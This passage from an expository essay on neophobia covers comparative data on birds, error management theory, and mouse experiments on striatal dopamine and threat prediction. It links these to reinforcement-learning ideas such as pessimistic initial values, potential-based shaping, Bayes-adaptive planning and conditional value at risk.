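| Birds in company instead of alone | 22 s longer | 28 s shorter to 75 s longer |

By this estimate, a species that eats five types of food hesitates about four minutes less than one that eats a single type. The trend comes from species with one to five food types. Only three species ate more than five types, and two of those were highly neophobic.

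The migration result is less secure, partly because its interval nearly reaches zero. When Miller and colleagues analysed the two trials separately instead of subtracting one from the other, migratory birds took about 100 seconds longer than residents to reach food even with no new object beside it. In that analysis, the object slowed migrants by about 45 seconds more than residents, but the interval included zero. Some of the difference may therefore be a general slowness to feed under test conditions. However, Mettke-Hofmann, Winkler and colleagues (2013), in *Migratory New World Blackbirds (Icterids) Are More Neophobic*, found the same pattern among six closely related species in the wild, which is useful support because about 90% of the ManyBirds subjects lived in captivity.

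Birds were more hesitant around the object in company than alone, although the team had expected a group to make them bolder by spreading the danger among its members. The separate latencies indicate that the object added about 156 seconds more delay for birds in company, but the difference scores in the table show no clear effect across all species. The birds may have waited for another to go first, picked up fear from their neighbours, or stayed back because a dominant bird controlled the food. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, because each bird had the same social setting throughout and the comparison is between different birds, often at different sites. In other settings, calm companions can make an animal bolder.

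Individual birds were fairly consistent. Repeatability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between individuals, was 0.52 for the time taken with the object present and 0.43 without it. In models that also took account of diet, migration and the other features, it was 0.61 with the object and only 0.27 for the extra delay. So a bird's overall speed in the test is more predictable than its reaction to novelty, although the extra delay is calculated by subtracting one noisy measurement from another, which would lower its repeatability anyway. The rounds were also only weeks apart, and *Novelty at second glance*, a meta-analysis of object tests, found strong repeatability overall but less in long-term studies.

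### Two ecological explanations

The ornithologist Russell Greenberg developed the neophobia threshold hypothesis, in which neophobia is a cause of specialisation because species that avoid new things seldom try new foods or habitats. Greenberg (1999), in *Relationships between juvenile object exploration and ecological specialisation in songbirds*, describes young songbirds that explore objects intensely before they become independent of their parents and grow neophobic as they mature. This timing could let a bird do much of its exploring while its parents still look after it, a little like training an agent in a practice environment.

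The diet result supports the hypothesis that specialists hesitate more, but the habitat results support it less. Species that use fewer types of habitat or avoid human-modified land did not have clearly longer extra delays. The data also don't show whether the neophobia or the narrow diet came first. Neophobia may keep a diet narrow, or a bird with a narrow diet may meet so little variety that any change seems threatening. Miller and colleagues allow for either explanation, or both.

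According to the dangerous niche hypothesis, neophobia protects animals, so species that face more danger should be more neophobic. Migrants stop briefly in many places and have little time to learn which local things are harmful, so they should be warier than residents. The ManyBirds data are consistent with this, with the reservations above. The hypothesis also predicts that large birds should hesitate less because they have fewer predators, but body mass had no detectable effect. Miller and colleagues also had a competing prediction that large birds should hesitate more, because they tend to live longer and may have more to lose.

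The two hypotheses seem to conflict over how variety affects boldness. Birds with broad diets meet many new things and are bold, while migrants meet many new places and are cautious. How often a species encounters novelty can't explain both results, but what it stands to gain or lose by approaching something new might.

### Why avoid something that is probably harmless

A bird that spends three minutes avoiding a harmless toy may be making a sensible mistake. *The evolution of error* (Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues, 2013) explains such behaviour with error management theory. An animal can flee from something harmless (a false alarm) or approach something dangerous (a miss). If misses do far more harm than false alarms, the animal does best by accepting many false alarms.

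Let p be the probability that the object is dangerous, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. Avoiding the object has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, and approaching it has an expected cost of pM. The animal should therefore avoid it when

p > F / (F + M)

If an animal loses one meal by avoiding a safe object (a false alarm) and the equivalent of 100 meals by approaching a dangerous one (a miss), it does better to avoid any object whose chance of being dangerous is above 1/101, or about 1%. If 2 out of every 100 new objects are dangerous, an animal that avoids all of them loses 98 meals, while one that approaches all of them loses the equivalent of 200. The cautious animal does better even though 98% of its alarms are false.

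Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, applies the same reasoning to anxiety, pain and vomiting, arguing that a mildly harmful defence against catastrophe should go off more often than it is needed, as a smoke detector does when someone burns toast. Better information reduces false alarms without making the animal less safe.

The 1% threshold assumes that a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm. When a miss means death, that ratio is probably much too low, because repeated risks of just under 1% soon make death likely. If death is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls to about 0.01%, and the animal could face 100 risks of that size with a 99% chance of survival.

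Animals can also lose more from false alarms than it seems. If the strange object is a feeder that would have supplied ten meals, an animal that avoids it for good loses all ten, and with M still at 100 the threshold rises from 1% to about 9%. This could explain why birds with broad diets hesitate less, since they can use more of the new things they find. Migrants may differ from residents mainly in p, because a brief visitor has less reason to assume that an unfamiliar thing is safe. (Miller and colleagues did not measure these losses or probabilities, so this is only one possible explanation of the results.) Hunger changes the losses too, and Trimmer, Ehlman and Sih, in *Predicting behavioural responses to novel organisms*, let the threshold vary with an animal's energy reserves.

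The formula assumes that avoidance works. Nesse's more general rule, in Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), compares the loss a defence causes with the harm it is expected to prevent. If keeping away removes only half the danger, harm must be about twice as likely to justify it. Brilot, Bateson and colleagues (2012) raise a related problem in *When is general wariness favored in avoiding multiple predator types?* A small bird that looks out for sparrowhawks may also spot a merlin, another bird of prey, but the same behaviour could be useless against a cat. General caution is worthwhile only if the response protects against whatever the unknown thing turns out to be. Keeping a distance probably does so more often than watching the sky.

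An animal could follow the rule by estimating the danger accurately and acting cautiously because mistakes are very harmful, or by overestimating the danger and acting on that belief. Both could produce the same behaviour. Johnson and colleagues suggest that evolution may often have favoured the biased belief because a brain can produce it faster or with less effort, and because animals rarely have good statistics on rare disasters. They cite a model by Bouskila and Blumstein in which animals that overestimate the risk of predation die less often than those with unbiased estimates. An artificial agent could use an unbiased estimate of the probability of harm and a separate penalty for mistakes. Its caution would then be easier to adjust when the penalty changes, provided that its designer could get a usable probability for things the agent has never met.

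### How dangerous surroundings spread caution

An animal's caution depends partly on where it has been living. Crane and Ferrari reviewed experiments on predator neophobia in many kinds of animals and distinguished baseline from induced neophobia. Baseline neophobia is how strongly animals react to a novel cue compared with a control. Induced neophobia is how much stronger that reaction becomes after a treatment such as exposure to predation risk.

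Crane and Ferrari found that baseline neophobia was stronger in birds and mammals than in other animals, and stronger towards new areas than towards other new cues. It was weaker in animals higher up the food chain, as expected if they have less to fear. It was also weaker in animals caught in the wild than in those reared in captivity, which seems surprising if neophobia depends only on danger. One possible reason is that wild animals have already met more things, so a test object is less new to them.

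Induced neophobia was about equally strong across animal groups and types of test cue, but weaker in juveniles and in animals higher up the food chain. Predation risk and social isolation both induced neophobia, but brain lesions had a stronger effect than either, so a rise in neophobia does not by itself show that an animal has judged danger sensibly.

In a more recent experiment, *Background predation risk induces anxiety-like behaviour and predator neophobia in zebrafish*, Thapa, Salahinejad and colleagues (2024) reported that zebrafish exposed to a background risk of predation showed anxiety-like behaviour and were wary of unfamiliar predator cues. Such results are striking because the fish become wary of a cue with no previous link to the danger they have experienced.

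Error management can explain this. Crane, Brown and colleagues (2020), in *An ecological framework of neophobia*, argue that greater risk and uncertainty make it dangerous to ignore new threats, so the animal should respond to weaker evidence. A fish's response to the same smell should therefore depend on its prior. Suppose again that failing to flee from a predator is 100 times as harmful as fleeing from something harmless. In a pond where one new smell in 1,000 comes from a predator, the fish should flee only if the smell has features about ten times as likely to come from a predator as from something harmless. In a pond where 5% of new smells come from predators, it should flee from every new smell unless the features are more than five times as likely to come from something harmless.

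This kind of caution seems to save lives. *A neuro‐behavioural model of neophobia* (Dorfman, Subach and Scharf, 2026) describes an experiment by Ferrari and colleagues in which young reef fish exposed to predator cues in captivity survived better after release into the wild than fish without that experience. But caution can outlast the danger that caused it. Crane and colleagues discuss animals that keep overreacting after a sudden move from a dangerous environment to a safe one. An animal that keeps avoiding new things has few chances to learn that they are now harmless.

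### One trait or several

Crane and colleagues distinguish five types of neophobia: towards foods, predators, other animals in social encounters, objects and places. Dorfman and colleagues counter that the types overlap. For example, a scarecrow is an object, but a raven may take it for a predator. Fear of a new place might also be fear of the predators that could live there.

The evidence for a single trait is mixed. Szabo and Ringler's geckos hesitated in all three situations, but that doesn't show that the individuals most afraid of new food were also wary of new places, as a single trait would require. *Socio-ecological correlates of neophobia in corvids* (2022) found that members of the crow family were consistent over time and across contexts, which supports a stable tendency at least within that group. Crane and Ferrari's review fits a combination of general caution and more specific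 fears. Baseline reactions depend on the type of cue, but the increase after a treatment is similar for all types, as though danger raised the general level of caution. Because the review compares different experiments, it can't show that this happens within one animal.

Dorfman and colleagues doubt that anything is completely new to an animal. They propose that the brain compares each stimulus with past experiences and innate fears, and that the animal reacts defensively if the stimulus is similar enough to something frightening. A bad experience widens the range of things that frighten the animal, and harmless experience narrows it through extinction (the decline of a fear response when nothing bad happens).

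This account and the cost argument could be tested against each other in nocturnal prey, many of which are in more danger on moonlit nights. Dorfman and colleagues predict that a new object will produce the same neophobia under a full moon as on a dark night, as long as the animal's innate fears, learning, recent experience and motivation are unchanged. If animals instead adjust their threshold to the current danger, they should be warier under the moon. The result would help a designer decide whether to base caution mainly on similarity to past harm or also on an estimate of the current danger.

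### What a delay can show about its cause

A longer delay beside a new object shows that something about the object held the animal back. It does not identify the reason. Dorfman and colleagues list four possible causes:

- more or worse bad experiences in the past
- a stronger tendency to learn fear and extend it to similar things
- more or stronger innate fears
- less harmless experience with things that were frightening at first

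Motivation can also hide fear. One field study of wild rats found no neophobia towards food, but the rats may have wanted the food enough to overcome their fear. In tests of new places, an animal that stays put may have little drive to explore without being afraid. *Neophobia is not only avoidance* attributes much of the confusion about what these tests measure to conflicting protocols in psychology and behavioural ecology.

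Signal detection theory offers another way to divide the causes of neophobia. It separates the ability to tell two things apart from the readiness to raise an alarm. In *Better safe than sorry: discriminability and response bias in adult food neophobia*, Foinant, Gagliardi and colleagues (2026) found that people who avoid new foods were both worse at discriminating between foods and more cautious in their responses. An agent that discriminates poorly needs better perception, and lowering its caution would only make it miss more dangers.

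Experiments can separate some of the causes. Suppose city birds hesitate less than country birds of the same species. Dorfman and colleagues propose raising both groups in the same laboratory. If the difference remains, it is probably innate. If it disappears, researchers can give both groups the same unpleasant experiences. An equal rise in neophobia would suggest that the groups had different experiences in the wild, while a rise in the country birds alone would suggest that the groups learn fear differently. Researchers have already compared domestic rats and birds with wild relatives raised in the same captive conditions. The domestic animals were less neophobic, so Dorfman and colleagues attribute the difference to innate fear.

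Even with this design, researchers infer the cause from behaviour. Brain recordings offer more direct evidence. In mice, they have linked avoidance of potential threats to dopamine in the tail of the striatum, the rearmost part of a structure deep in the brain.

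## How the mouse brain assigns danger to an object it has never met

Dopamine is a chemical messenger best known for its role in reward learning. Neurons in the midbrain release it in the ventral striatum, the lower part of the striatum, in amounts that track the reward prediction error, the δ of reinforcement learning. The level rises when an outcome is better than predicted and dips when an expected reward doesn't arrive. The tail of the striatum gets its dopamine from a different group of neurons. Watabe-Uchida and Uchida, in *Multiple Dopamine Systems*, argue that these neurons carry a prediction error for threat, giving a mouse separate trial-and-error learning systems for reward and danger.

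Since it can't safely wait for a first injury, the threat system needs a starting estimate of danger.

### Cautious visits, then engagement or avoidance

In *Striatal dopamine explains novelty-induced behavioral dynamics and individual variability in threat prediction* (2022), Akiti, Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues filmed 26 mice as they met an unfamiliar object. Each mouse first spent two 25-minute sessions in an empty arena, 60 cm square. On the third day, one corner held either toy building blocks or a rubber dog toy, which the mouse could approach or avoid. Software tracked each mouse's nose, ears and base of the tail.

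In the first ten minutes, every mouse approached the object nose first with its tail behind, a kind of behaviour researchers call risk assessment. Some mice later began to let their tails come closer to the object than their noses, which Akiti and colleagues count as engagement, while others never did so in a whole session. Some spent more time in the object's corner than they had when it was empty, and others spent less. These differences lasted. The time a mouse spent near the object on the first day correlated with the time it spent there on the second day (0.87) and the fourth (0.66), but showed no clear correlation with the time it had spent in the empty corner.

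A second comparison separated the newness of the object from the surprise of finding it there. Nine mice had spent 30 minutes a day with the object in their home cages for several days, while another nine had a plastic cup instead. Both groups approached cautiously at first, but the mice that knew the object soon switched to engagement and spent more time near it. Surprise therefore seems enough to start the cautious approaches, but unfamiliarity also delays or prevents the switch to engagement.

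Akiti and colleagues then used a toxin to destroy the dopamine neurons that project to the tail of the striatum in 17 mice, and gave 17 others a sham operation. All the mice approached the object cautiously at first, but those without these neurons later exposed their tails more often and stayed near the object longer. Automated posture analysis showed that they also made one typical cautious approach movement, and the cautious retreat that usually followed it, less often than the other mice. When they did make that approach, the retreat followed just as reliably, which suggests that a mouse chooses how to retreat before it reaches the object.

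Akiti and colleagues measured dopamine directly in the tail of the striatum in another 15 mice. Dopamine rose when the mouse was closest to the object, around the moment it turned back. Mice with larger average responses spent less time near the object and took longer to expose their tails, and three never did. The responses shrank over repeated visits. After accounting for this decline, they found that the size of a response was still related to how the mouse approached on its next visit, but no longer to how it was approaching on the current one. A teaching signal would produce this pattern, because it changes later behaviour more than the movement already under way.

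### A default threat and what learning does to it

Akiti and colleagues first tried a model in which the object was harmful. The simulated mouse learned to predict the harm, its prediction rose and levelled off, and it ended up avoiding the object. This model can't explain why some mice engaged with the object, and the real object had not harmed any of the mice.

In their second model, the object does nothing, but the mouse starts with a positive prediction of threat at the object's location. They call this default a "shaping bonus", a term from work on reward. The mouse then learns from the usual prediction error, with threat in place of reward:

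δ = threat received + γP(next moment) − P(now)

On the first visit, the mouse predicts high threat at the object by default, but none just before reaching it. This increase produces a positive prediction error, which raises the threat predicted for the earlier moment. After several visits, the mouse predicts threat while it is still approaching, although nothing bad has ever happened. Meanwhile, contact with the object causes no harm, so the default prediction shrinks. This eventually lowers the earlier prediction too, so fear of the approach rises at first and later fades if the mouse keeps visiting.

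The mouse's default estimate of danger comes from the object's physical salience, meaning its intensity as a stimulus, such as how loud, bright or large it is. Salience is quick to compute and works for things the animal has never met, but it is a crude guide, since a firework would rate as more dangerous than a motionless snake. Akiti and colleagues inferred each animal's default from its own dopamine response, relying on earlier recordings in which dopamine in the tail of the striatum increased with the intensity of a stimulus. They did not compare objects of different salience.

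The model also includes uncertainty, since a low estimate of threat is not much comfort to an animal that has hardly any data. It tracks this with a Kalman filter, a standard method for updating an estimate's uncertainty as measurements arrive:

K = p / (p + m)

p ← (1 − K)p

Here p is the variance of the estimate and m is the variance of the noise in each measurement. Both start at 1, so p is 1 on the first visit, 1/2 on the second and 1/n on the nth. The mouse compares a threshold of 0.2 with a band of √(2/n) on either side of its prediction. It engages once the whole band is below the threshold, avoids the object once the whole band is above it, and otherwise keeps making cautious visits. By this rule, even a mouse that predicts zero threat needs just over 50 visits before it engages.

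This explains why mice were briefly cautious towards a familiar object in a new place. Their experience at home had removed the default threat, but they were uncertain again in the arena. In the model, uncertainty depends only on the number of visits, so a nasty surprise would not increase it. It also has no effect on the learning rate, which stays at 0.02.

### The avoidance trap

A version with two states, "near the object" and "at the object", shows how this can go wrong. It leaves out uncertainty and discounting. Let the default threat at the object be 1, the learning rate 0.1 and the real harm zero. On each visit, the prediction at the object moves a tenth of the way to zero, so after n visits it is 0.9ⁿ. The prediction near the object moves a tenth of the way towards the value that the object had at the start of the visit. Starting from zero, it reaches

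P(near) = 0.1n × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹

For a default of 0.7, every prediction is 0.7 times as large.

| Visits | At the object, default 1 | Near the object, default 1 | Near the object, default 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| 40 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

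Suppose the animal stays away once the prediction near the object exceeds 0.3. With a default of 1, the prediction crosses this threshold on the fifth visit. The animal then stops visiting, so both predictions stop changing and the later rows no longer apply to it. If something had forced it to continue, the prediction near the object would have peaked after nine or ten visits and dropped back below the threshold on the 19th. With a default of 0.7, the prediction peaks at about 0.27, so the animal keeps visiting and learns that the object is harmless.

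An animal that starts with a default of 0.78 eventually avoids the object for good, while one that starts at 0.77 eventually engages with it. Small differences in the default can therefore lead to large and lasting differences in behaviour, which is roughly what Akiti and colleagues saw in their mice. Slower learning doesn't help much. With a learning rate of 0.02, the prediction still peaks at 0.37 times the default, but after about 50 visits instead of ten.

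The animal in this example also touches the object five times before starting to avoid it. If the first touch were deadly, a default that applied only at the object would come too late. Akiti and colleagues point out that a default could also apply at a distance, to whatever the animal can see or smell from there. Without such a default, only the animal's cautious posture protects it on the first few visits.

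The experiments are consistent with the trap but don't prove that it kept particular mice away. It fits both the lasting differences between individuals and the boldness of mice that had been given plenty of harmless contact at home. A better test would be to give avoidant mice some harmless contact with the object and see whether they then engage. Akiti and colleagues present an alternative model that also reproduces the general pattern. In it, the tail of the striatum predicts how surprising the object will be, and the mouse investigates when the predicted surprise is moderate but avoids the object when it is too high. The two explanations can't be distinguished from the behaviour alone.

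### Switching the signal on and off

Earlier work from the same laboratory supports the idea of a default. In *Opposite initialization to novel cues in dopamine signaling*, Menegas, Babayan and colleagues (2017) recorded dopamine neurons' activity while mice smelled odours for the first time. The response in the tail of the striatum was strong from the first presentation, before the mouse could know what the odour predicted, and declined over the next 30 presentations. The ventral striatum did not respond to a new odour, even on the first trial. In untrained mice, it took about two weeks to develop a response to an odour that predicted water.

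The reward system's prediction therefore started at zero and grew, while activity in the tail started high and fell. Tail activity fell more slowly for odours followed by an air puff than for odours followed by nothing, so it also depended on what the mouse was learning.

In *Dopamine neurons projecting to the posterior striatum reinforce avoidance of threatening stimuli*, Menegas, Akiti and colleagues (2018) tested whether this dopamine affects behaviour. Mice chose between two ports that gave the same amount of water, and at one port the researchers also activated dopamine fibres with light. Mice preferred that port when the fibres were in the ventral striatum and avoided it when the fibres were in the tail. Activating fibres in the tail also partly restored avoidance of a familiar object, which is close to what the model predicts if a high threat signal returns.

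Mice that had lost these neurons stopped avoiding a port where they got an air puff, but according to Watabe-Uchida and Uchida, they still learned to avoid one where the water was bitter or there was less of it. In *Double threat in striatal dopamine signaling*, Siciliano, Mills and Tye (2018) suggest that the tail of the striatum responds to things that could mean bodily harm and call for immediate action, rather than to everything unpleasant. A rush of air might be a predator, but a mouse can deal with bitter water by drinking elsewhere. A constrained Markov decision process similarly separates harm from reward, though most designers' cost functions cover a broader class of bad outcomes than this brain signal does.

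Harvard MCB's *Reward and Threat* reports that mice without these dopamine neurons at first retreated from unfamiliar objects about as much as other mice, but stopped retreating sooner. The dopamine seems to maintain avoidance, and something else must produce the first retreat. Some dopamine neurons also release glutamate, another messenger, but its loss probably did not cause these effects. Siciliano and colleagues note that mice whose dopamine neurons could not release glutamate still retreated normally.

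### Mice and the monster

In these experiments, a mouse lost little by staying away from the object. In *Dopamine in the tail of the striatum facilitates avoidance in threat–reward conflicts*, Tsutsui-Kimura, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested mice that could miss out on water by staying away. A thirsty mouse left a shelter to get water in an open arena with a "monster" at the far end. When the mouse crossed an invisible line, the monster charged back and forth with a loud noise until the mouse returned to the shelter. It never hurt the mouse.

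On the first trial, all 24 mice crossed the line and most then fled without drinking. As the day went on, they turned back before the line more often, and closer to the shelter. A motionless monster had little effect on mice that had never seen it move, but mice that had seen it charge the day before usually avoided it. So the mice had learned to predict threat from the sight of the monster as well as from its charge, much as the prediction of threat spreads from the object to the approach in Akiti and colleagues' model.

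Dopamine in the tail of the striatum rose when the monster charged. A large monster raised it more than a small one did, and mice avoided the large one more. Across 19 mice, the average dopamine response correlated with how often the animal went without water (r = 0.69). Mice lacking the neurons that release this dopamine collected water normally when there was no monster, and they also collected it when there was one, starting with the first trial. They had noticed the monster, since they hurried back to the shelter as quickly as other mice did. A drug that raised dopamine in the tail made mice avoid a small monster that most untreated mice ignored.

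The first-trial result differs from the 2018 finding that mice without these neurons reacted normally to air puffs at first. Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues suggest that a mouse has to estimate how dangerous a charging monster is, while an air puff hits its eye directly. The dopamine may therefore influence the mouse's current decision as well as what it learns for next time. Experiments with light-activated fibres support both roles. Extra dopamine immediately strengthened some neurons' responses to a sight and sound, and the responses were still stronger the next day.

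Over several days, the mice got better at reaching the water, almost entirely because they more often kept going after the monster charged. The rate at which they turned back before the line did not clearly decline over the first three days. The avoidance trap could explain this, because a mouse can find out that the charge is harmless only by crossing the line.

The mice still ran back to the shelter quickly after they had become good at getting the water. This suggests that they remembered the threat and had learned to act despite it, which differs from simple extinction of fear. Two groups of neurons in the tail of the striatum, which carry different dopamine receptors, had opposite effects. Destroying the neurons with the D1 receptor reduced avoidance from the first day. Mice whose D2 neurons were destroyed behaved normally on the first day but did not improve afterwards. An agent could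 imitate this by keeping its estimate of danger and learning separately when a reward is worth the risk.

Thirst gave these mice a reason to go back. In the novel-object experiment, the mice had no food or water to collect from the object, so they lost almost nothing by avoiding it. *Intersect between brain mechanisms of conditioned threat, active avoidance, and reward*, a 2025 review, makes the general point that there is little reason to test whether a threat is real when avoiding it has no downside.

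Mice also seem to adapt to a threat only when their dopamine response to it fades. Hokkaido University's *Beyond threat lies the reward* describes an experiment by Tsuruga and colleagues (2026) in which one odour was followed by water, another by an air puff and a third by nothing. At first, mice learned to blink at the odour that came before the puff. With repetition they blinked less, their dopamine response to the puff declined, and they began to lick earlier in anticipation of water. When the researchers used light to prevent this decline, the mice were slower to get used to the puff and worse at seeking the water. A threat signal that doesn't fade can therefore interfere with learning about rewards elsewhere.

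### Whether the signal is really about threat

The evidence that this dopamine promotes avoidance is strong, because removing it and adding it have opposite effects. It is less certain that the signal is the threat prediction error in Akiti and colleagues' model.

Some findings favour that interpretation. Menegas and colleagues (2017) found that the response to an air puff was smaller when an odour had predicted it, as expected of a prediction error. Zafiri, Salinas-Hernández and colleagues (2024) also report an aversive prediction error in these neurons, and found that mice need these neurons to learn fear.

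But a full prediction error should also fall below its normal level when an expected threat doesn't arrive. Menegas and colleagues saw no such dip when they left out an expected air puff. In the model, an animal learns that an object is harmless through negative errors. In the model's full version, these errors are small and spread over the time after contact, so recordings could easily miss them. Or another part of the brain may do the unlearning.

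The neurons also respond to things that are not threats. In the 2017 recordings, their activity rose in response to water and to a tone about as quiet as the background noise in the room. Watabe-Uchida and Uchida later found that much of the response to water disappeared when other sounds masked the noise of its delivery, so the water result is weaker evidence that the neurons signal more than threat. *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* reports that dopamine in the tail also rose during movement. In a task where mice chose between two sides, it rose as they moved towards the side opposite the recording site. This signal might help mice learn to repeat movements whether or not the results are good.

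In *Dopamine in the ventral and tail of striatum*, Green, Iyer and colleagues (2026) used the monster task again and recorded in both areas at once. Dopamine in the tail depended on how close the mouse was to the monster and which way it was facing, which they interpret as a response to what the mouse is sensing at that moment. Dopamine in the ventral striatum followed the mouse's speed towards its current goal, whether the water or the shelter, which is how a prediction error for the value of places would behave. Destroying the dopamine neurons that project to the ventral striatum made mice worse not only at pursuing distant rewards but also at avoiding the threat.

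So the division between a reward system and a threat system is probably too neat. The reward system seems to help with reaching shelter, which is a goal like any other. Novelty blurs the division too, since *Noise-evoked dopamine dynamics in the nucleus accumbens and tail of the striatum* reports a brief dopamine rise at the first burst of noise in several animals' nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum. Engineers can still use the model. Treating new things as threats by default, and letting experience correct this, may be a good design even if dopamine in the tail of the striatum is only partly responsible for this behavior in mice.

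### Pessimistic values and shaping in reinforcement learning

The simplest equivalent in RL is a pessimistic initial value. A default threat of 1 becomes an initial value of −1, whereas an optimistic agent would start with a high one.

A designer could instead penalize the agent every time it touched something unfamiliar, but a penalty that never fades changes the task. Suppose a trip to an object and back earns a food reward of 0.5. With a penalty of 1, the trip is worth −0.5, so even an agent that knew everything about the object would stay at home.

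Ng, Harada and Russell solved this problem in 1999 with potential-based shaping, which Akiti and colleagues cite as a basis for their own model. The designer gives each state a potential, Φ(s), and adds the following amount to the reward for each move from s to s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If the potential is −1 at the object and 0 everywhere else, with no discounting, the agent loses 1 when it arrives and gains 1 when it leaves. These cancel, so the trip is still worth 0.5.

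The same thing happens on any route. From a starting state s₀, the shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Each potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, provided the last term shrinks to zero through discounting or the episode ends in a state with zero potential. This amount depends on where the agent starts but not on what it does. Shaping therefore changes the total for every policy by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same.

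In 2003, Wiewiora proved that this kind of shaping has the same effect on learning as adding the potentials to the agent's initial values, given the same experiences. The mouse model's default threat is an example of this, so it can influence early behaviour without making a harmless object permanently frightening, as long as the mouse keeps visiting.

The theorem identifies the best policy, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will find it. The usual proofs that RL methods learn correct values assume that the agent keeps trying every action in every state, which a pessimistic agent may not do. Suppose it estimates the value of the trip to the object at −1, the true value is 0.5 and staying at home is worth 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate would rise above zero after 11 trips. But an agent that always picks the action with the higher estimate would stay at home every time,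 so it would never correct its estimate.

An agent that overestimates the value of a trip corrects the mistake by making the trip. If it expects 1 from a trip worth −0.5, it stops after 11 trips, when its estimate has fallen below zero. Akiti and colleagues note that shaping with a bonus, which draws an animal towards food, also produces the visits it needs for learning, while shaping with a default threat does not.

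Occasional random actions would get the pessimistic agent out of the trap, but slowly. If it chose at random between going and staying 1% of the time, it would need about 2,200 decisions on average to make 11 trips, and it would visit deadly objects just as often. A need such as thirst is more selective, because it sends the animal back only where there is something to gain. An intrinsic reward for investigating is also more selective, and Shen and colleagues included one in their planning model of the same 26 mice.

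Engineers who use a Kalman filter usually let its uncertainty grow between measurements, because the thing they are measuring may have changed. Akiti and colleagues' model leaves this out, so a mouse's uncertainty stays constant while it avoids the object. If the uncertainty grew with time, the band around the prediction would eventually include the threshold again, and the mouse would go back for another cautious look.

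## Short, cautious visits: a planning model of approach and retreat

The real timid mice kept visiting the object, though less often over time and with their tails behind them. The learned-threat model doesn't reproduce this, because its mice never go back once they begin to avoid the object. Shen and colleagues explain the visits, and the retreats between them, as planning. Their simulated mouse has beliefs about how dangerous the object is, looks a few steps ahead, and visits when the likely gain seems worth the danger.

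### Planning with an uncertain belief

An ordinary Markov decision process has fixed probabilities, and a planner needs to know them. A Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process covers the case where the agent doesn't. It adds the agent's belief to its state, so that a state is now a pair: where the agent is, and what it thinks the world is like. Each observation changes the belief by Bayes' rule:

new belief in a world ∝ old belief in that world × probability of the observation in that world

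A plan can take into account what the agent will learn along the way and how it will use that information. Suppose an object has a 30% chance of being a feeder that gives +1 on every visit and a 70% chance of being a nuisance that gives −1, and the agent has time for ten visits. A single visit yields 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, so an agent that ignored learning would stay at home. But the first visit shows which kind of object it is, and the agent can skip the other nine if the object is a nuisance. Visiting once and then deciding whether to return yields 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 1 = +2.3 on average.

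An agent that follows the best such plan is Bayes-optimal. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a racing driver who brakes a few times to find out how slippery the track is and accepts a slower first run. The agent needs no separate rule for exploring, because it explores whenever the information is worth the time and risk. The plan also accounts for any risk of death, since a dead animal can't use what it has learned. The plan depends on the agent's prior, so a Bayes-optimal agent with a bad prior can still make bad choices.

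### Nest, object and imagined predator

The simulated mouse can wait at a "nest", which stands for everywhere in the arena away from the object. From there it can approach the object cautiously, with its tail behind, or confidently, with its tail exposed. At the object it can stay or leave, but it must leave after four turns. The mouse also plans for the possibility that a predator detects it, in which case it either escapes or dies, although this never happened in the experiment. A confident approach gives the mouse more information per turn but a lower chance of escape.

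The chance of detection rises with time at the object. After τ turns there, it is

h(τ) = 1 − (1 − θ₁)(1 − θ₂)…(1 − θ_τ)

This is the hazard function, and each θ is the danger that one more turn adds. The model sets θ₁ to zero. The mouse doesn't know the other θs, so its belief about each is a Beta distribution, Beta(a, b). The parameters a and b can be thought of as the numbers of imagined past turns with and without a predator. The mean is a/(a + b), and every safe turn adds 1 to b.

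The table shows two mice that begin with the same average estimate of 0.25 for each of θ₂, θ₃ and θ₄. One has a loose belief, Beta(1, 3), and the other a firm one, Beta(10, 30). Both then make ten safe visits of two turns.

| Turns at the object | Estimated hazard at the start, both mice | After ten visits, loose belief | After ten visits, firm belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
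| 3 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.55 |

Short visits also make longer ones look safer, even though neither mouse has ever stayed for three turns, because the danger of turn two is part of the danger of turns three and four. A mouse can therefore lengthen its visits step by step, much as SafeOpt works outwards from settings already found to be safe.

The hazard drops back to its starting level whenever the mouse returns to the nest, as though the predator had lost track of it. The mouse retreats because danger builds up during a visit and resets between visits, which makes several short visits safer than one long one. The reset is a strong assumption, and Shen and colleagues point out that a clever predator would wait until the mouse had relaxed.

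The intrinsic reward that draws the mouse to the object comes from a pool, G, which starts at G₀ and changes on every turn:

G ← min[(1 − ω)G + f, G₀]

Here ω is the share of the pool that the mouse collects in one turn at the object (zero elsewhere), and f is the rate at which the pool refills. The refilling represents forgetting, or the possibility that the object has changed. The pool refills continuously, but the mouse usually drains it faster while at the object.

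A confident turn collects 1.1/G₀ of the pool, and a cautious turn collects 0.89 times as much. A confident turn is therefore worth 1.1 when the pool is full, whatever the pool's size, and a bigger pool mainly makes the drive last longer. Suppose G₀ is 10, f is 0.1 and the pool has fallen to 5. A cautious visit of two turns lowers it to about 4.3, and the mouse then needs about eight turns away to bring it back to 5. So visits become rarer as the novelty wears off, but they don't stop. In a fully Bayesian model, this drive would come from the mouse's beliefs about possible rewards. Shen and colleagues used the pool because it takes much less computation.

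### Conditional value at risk

The last part of the model is the mouse's attitude to bad outcomes. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average outcome within the worst fraction α of cases:

CVaR_α(Z) = (1/α) ∫₀^α q(u) du

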